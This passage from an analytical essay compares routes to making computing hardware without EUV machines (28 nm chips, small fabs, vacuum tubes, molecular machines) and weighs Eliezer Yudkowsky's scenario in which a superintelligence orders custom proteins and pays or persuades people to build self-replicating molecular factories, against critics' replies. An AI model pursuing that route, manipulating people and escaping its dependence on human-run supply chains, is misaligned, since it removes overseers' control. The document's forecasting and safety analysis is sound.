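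At the earlier central estimate of one petaFLOP/s per robot, each robot would need about 11 of these chips, and ten million robots would need about 109 million. A 300 mm wafer holds about 177 chips, so making them would take about 610,000 wafers, before any losses to defects. That is less than a month's output of the world's leading-edge fabs in 2024, although these chips would be made in fabs at older nodes. An AI without EUV could therefore run a large robot workforce.

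The penalty grows quickly at much older nodes. As a rough rule, a circuit's area rises with the square of the feature size, and its energy per calculation rises with the feature size times the square of the voltage. Moving from 28 nanometres at 0.9 volts to 1,000 nanometres at 5 volts, roughly the technology of the late 1980s, multiplies the energy by about 1,100. A system that matched eleven 28-nanometre chips using 815 watts in total would use about 900 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $630,000 a year, more than twice the $280,000 that the robot's work is worth.

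Old nodes are good enough for many controllers, though. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors with features of 10,000 nanometres. The American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with 1,200 transistors at a similar scale in his parents' garage. A Japanese programme called Minimal Fab has developed machines about 30 centimetres wide that process half-inch wafers one at a time in sealed containers, so the building needs no cleanroom. Such a fab can make small batches quickly but produces very few chips per machine.

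Small fabs also buy from the established suppliers. Compound Semiconductor's *Xiver adds to manufacturing capabilities* reports that a speciality chip maker in Eindhoven bought a DUV machine from ASML in 2026. The model belongs to a family that dates from the 1990s. These older tools are much simpler than EUV machines, so an AI with good machine shops could probably learn to make them sooner.

Some researchers want to skip printing and etching and add material only where the circuit needs it. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine that can deposit extremely thin layers of more than 450 materials in chosen places. The machine is meant for laboratories developing new materials, not for mass production.

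### Vacuum tubes and printed motors

Alex Ellery proposes self-replicating lunar machines that use vacuum tubes instead of silicon chips. The tubes would control 3D-printed electric motors, which he chose because motors drive almost every machine a factory needs. A vacuum tube is a switch or amplifier in which a hot electrode releases electrons into a vacuum, and a charged grid lets them pass or stops them. Tubes can be made without a cleanroom from metals such as tungsten and nickel, plus glass or ceramic, and the Moon already has the vacuum they need.

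Vacuum tubes can control factory machines. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a few hundred of them to control a milling machine. A controller as capable as Intel's first microprocessor would need a few thousand tubes and, at about one watt each, would use a few kilowatts. Such a controller would be reasonable for a furnace or a large lathe but too heavy and hot for a robot's arm.

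A modern AI model is far beyond them. Suppose that 1,000 tubes can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total a million times a second. That is two calculations each time, so each tube contributes 2,000 a second, and a robot that needed one petaFLOP/s would need

10¹⁵ / 2,000 = 5 × 10¹¹ tubes.

Controlling one robot with 500 billion vacuum tubes would take 500 gigawatts if each tube used one watt. That is about a seventh of the world's average electricity output. ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, lost about one of its 18,000 tubes every two days. At that rate, about 160 of the robot's tubes would fail every second.

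Ellery proposes using analogue neural networks instead of a general-purpose computer. In an analogue network, each connection can be a resistor, and tubes are needed only where signals from many connections combine. A network the size of Nvidia's 2.2-billion-parameter robot model would need 2.2 billion resistors and, if each tube served 1,000 connections, 2.2 million tubes and about two megawatts. The equipment would fill a building but use far less power than a general-purpose tube computer, and it might serve many robots in turn. However, today's models also multiply changing signals by one another, which fixed resistors can't do, and nobody has built an analogue tube network anywhere near this size.

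Ellery's approach could therefore reduce an industry's need for controllers in large stationary machines. The industry would still need accelerators.

### Building with molecules

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more radical alternative in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in *Nanosystems* (1992). Molecular machines would build diamond-like parts atom by atom, holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the design required. He calculated that such a factory could double its own capital in about three hours. It could also build mechanical computers that used sliding rods a few atoms thick in place of transistors and carried out 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt, thousands of times more than current chips.

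These are calculations about machines that nobody knows how to build. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to control each atom separately and would stick to the ones they carried. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers and that enzymes already position molecules precisely. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would eventually perform. Laboratories have since folded DNA into complicated shapes and designed new proteins, but they have not built a general-purpose assembler.

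Living things show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and some bacteria double in less than an hour. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to rebuild an economy, so they based their estimates on animals with brains. They suggest that small replicators might multiply first and then, on a signal or on instructions from an AI, switch to building larger machines.

Animals and most bacteria grow quickly because they eat ready-made molecules, whereas factories have to extract metals from rock, which takes much more energy. Plants are a closer comparison because they build themselves from air, water and dissolved minerals. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in one and a half to four and a half days. But plant growth is limited by sunlight, which averages about 200 watts per square metre. If a solar-powered replicator turned 5% of that into new material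 that takes 20 megajoules per kilogram to make, it would add about 43 grams per square metre a day. A thin film of 100 grams per square metre could double in a little over two days, but once it covered the available ground, sunlight would limit it to adding the same amount every day.

Brains are also evidence that computers can grow without fabs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while half an H100, the central estimate of chip capacity for one robot, uses 350. But a brain takes years to grow and train, and nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 nerve cells in a dish had learned to play a simple version of Pong. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many nerve cells, and the experiment still used a silicon chip to pass signals to and from the cells.

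DNA circuits are even further from replacing chips. In 2011 two Caltech researchers used 130 DNA strands to calculate the square roots of four-bit numbers, a task that took hours.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not have to wait for human industry. In his example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI sends DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a simple molecular factory, which builds tougher machines that replicate using sunlight and elements from the air. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do and expects it would find a better method.

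The argument relies on the AI needing very few experiments. Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn far more from each observation than people do. He also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, because critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem.

Molecular experiments are also faster than chip experiments. A laboratory can order DNA, have bacteria make the protein and test the result in perhaps one or two weeks, which allows 25 to 50 rounds a year, compared with three or four at a fab working on the newest nodes. Laboratories can also test thousands of variants at once for little money. A shortage of wafers wouldn't slow this work down.

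Some critics reply that AlphaFold 2 shows how much experimental work the AI would need. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines. A physicist who blogs as titotal found in a 2023 review of the field that work on building diamond atom by atom consisted mostly of simulations. Predicting how a natural protein folds is also easier than designing thousands of new parts that have to work together.

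*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, argues that a superintelligence would depend on human-run chip supply for at least 10 to 20 years and couldn't design around it. It notes that Samsung has the same machines as TSMC but, by the post's figures, had a yield of about 50% at 3 nanometres in 2025, compared with more than 90% at TSMC. Like Rapidus's troubles, this gap suggests that equipment isn't enough without experience. But the gap doesn't support the figure of 10 to 20 years, because it shows how quickly people learn from one another, not how quickly an AI with access to TSMC's records and engineers could learn.

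The two views conflict only if the AI needs new chips before it has another way to compute. In Yudkowsky's example the AI runs on existing hardware, which should last several years. A shortage of new chips would hardly matter if molecular machines took two years to develop, but if they took 20, the AI would have to keep fabs running or find someone to do it. Davidson and Hadshar allow for a middle case, in which AI develops nanotechnology before the robot factories, and growth starts faster.

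We can't run an experiment that would settle the question, but smaller experiments would help. If AI systems began designing working molecular machines with many moving parts in a handful of attempts, Yudkowsky's view would become much more plausible. If each new part still took hundreds of attempts, the molecular route would probably take longer than building more fabs.

### Which routes avoid the wait?

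| Route | What it would make less scarce | What the industry would have to wait for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | EUV machines, for some layers | Durable templates and better alignment |
| Electron beams | Masks, and EUV machines for small batches | Machines with tens of thousands of beams |
| Free-electron lasers | EUV machines, if existing ones print faster | Accelerators beside the fabs, and tests with ASML |
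| X-ray lithography | ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors | New coatings, masks and optics, and a complete chip process |
| 28 nm accelerators | EUV machines | More DUV machines and about nine times the silicon |
| Small fabs | Controllers | Many small machines, each with low output |
| Vacuum tubes | Controllers in stationary machines | Tube factories and frequent repairs |
| Molecular machines | Fabs of every kind | An unknown number of discoveries |

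Older nodes are the quickest option, because chip makers already know the processes and can buy the tools. Any new printing method would also need trial and error to raise its yield.

Whether older nodes could eventually overtake EUV in total computing depends on how much faster their suppliers can expand. Suppose EUV fabs and 28-nanometre fabs start with the same number of wafers for AI chips, and EUV output grows by 30% a year. Making up for the ninefold disadvantage in computing per wafer would take about ten and a half years if 28-nanometre output grew by 60% a year, and about five if it doubled every year. Until then, the older fabs would be worth building mainly as an addition to EUV, or as a fallback for a country that can't buy it. China already uses repeated DUV exposures as such a fallback.
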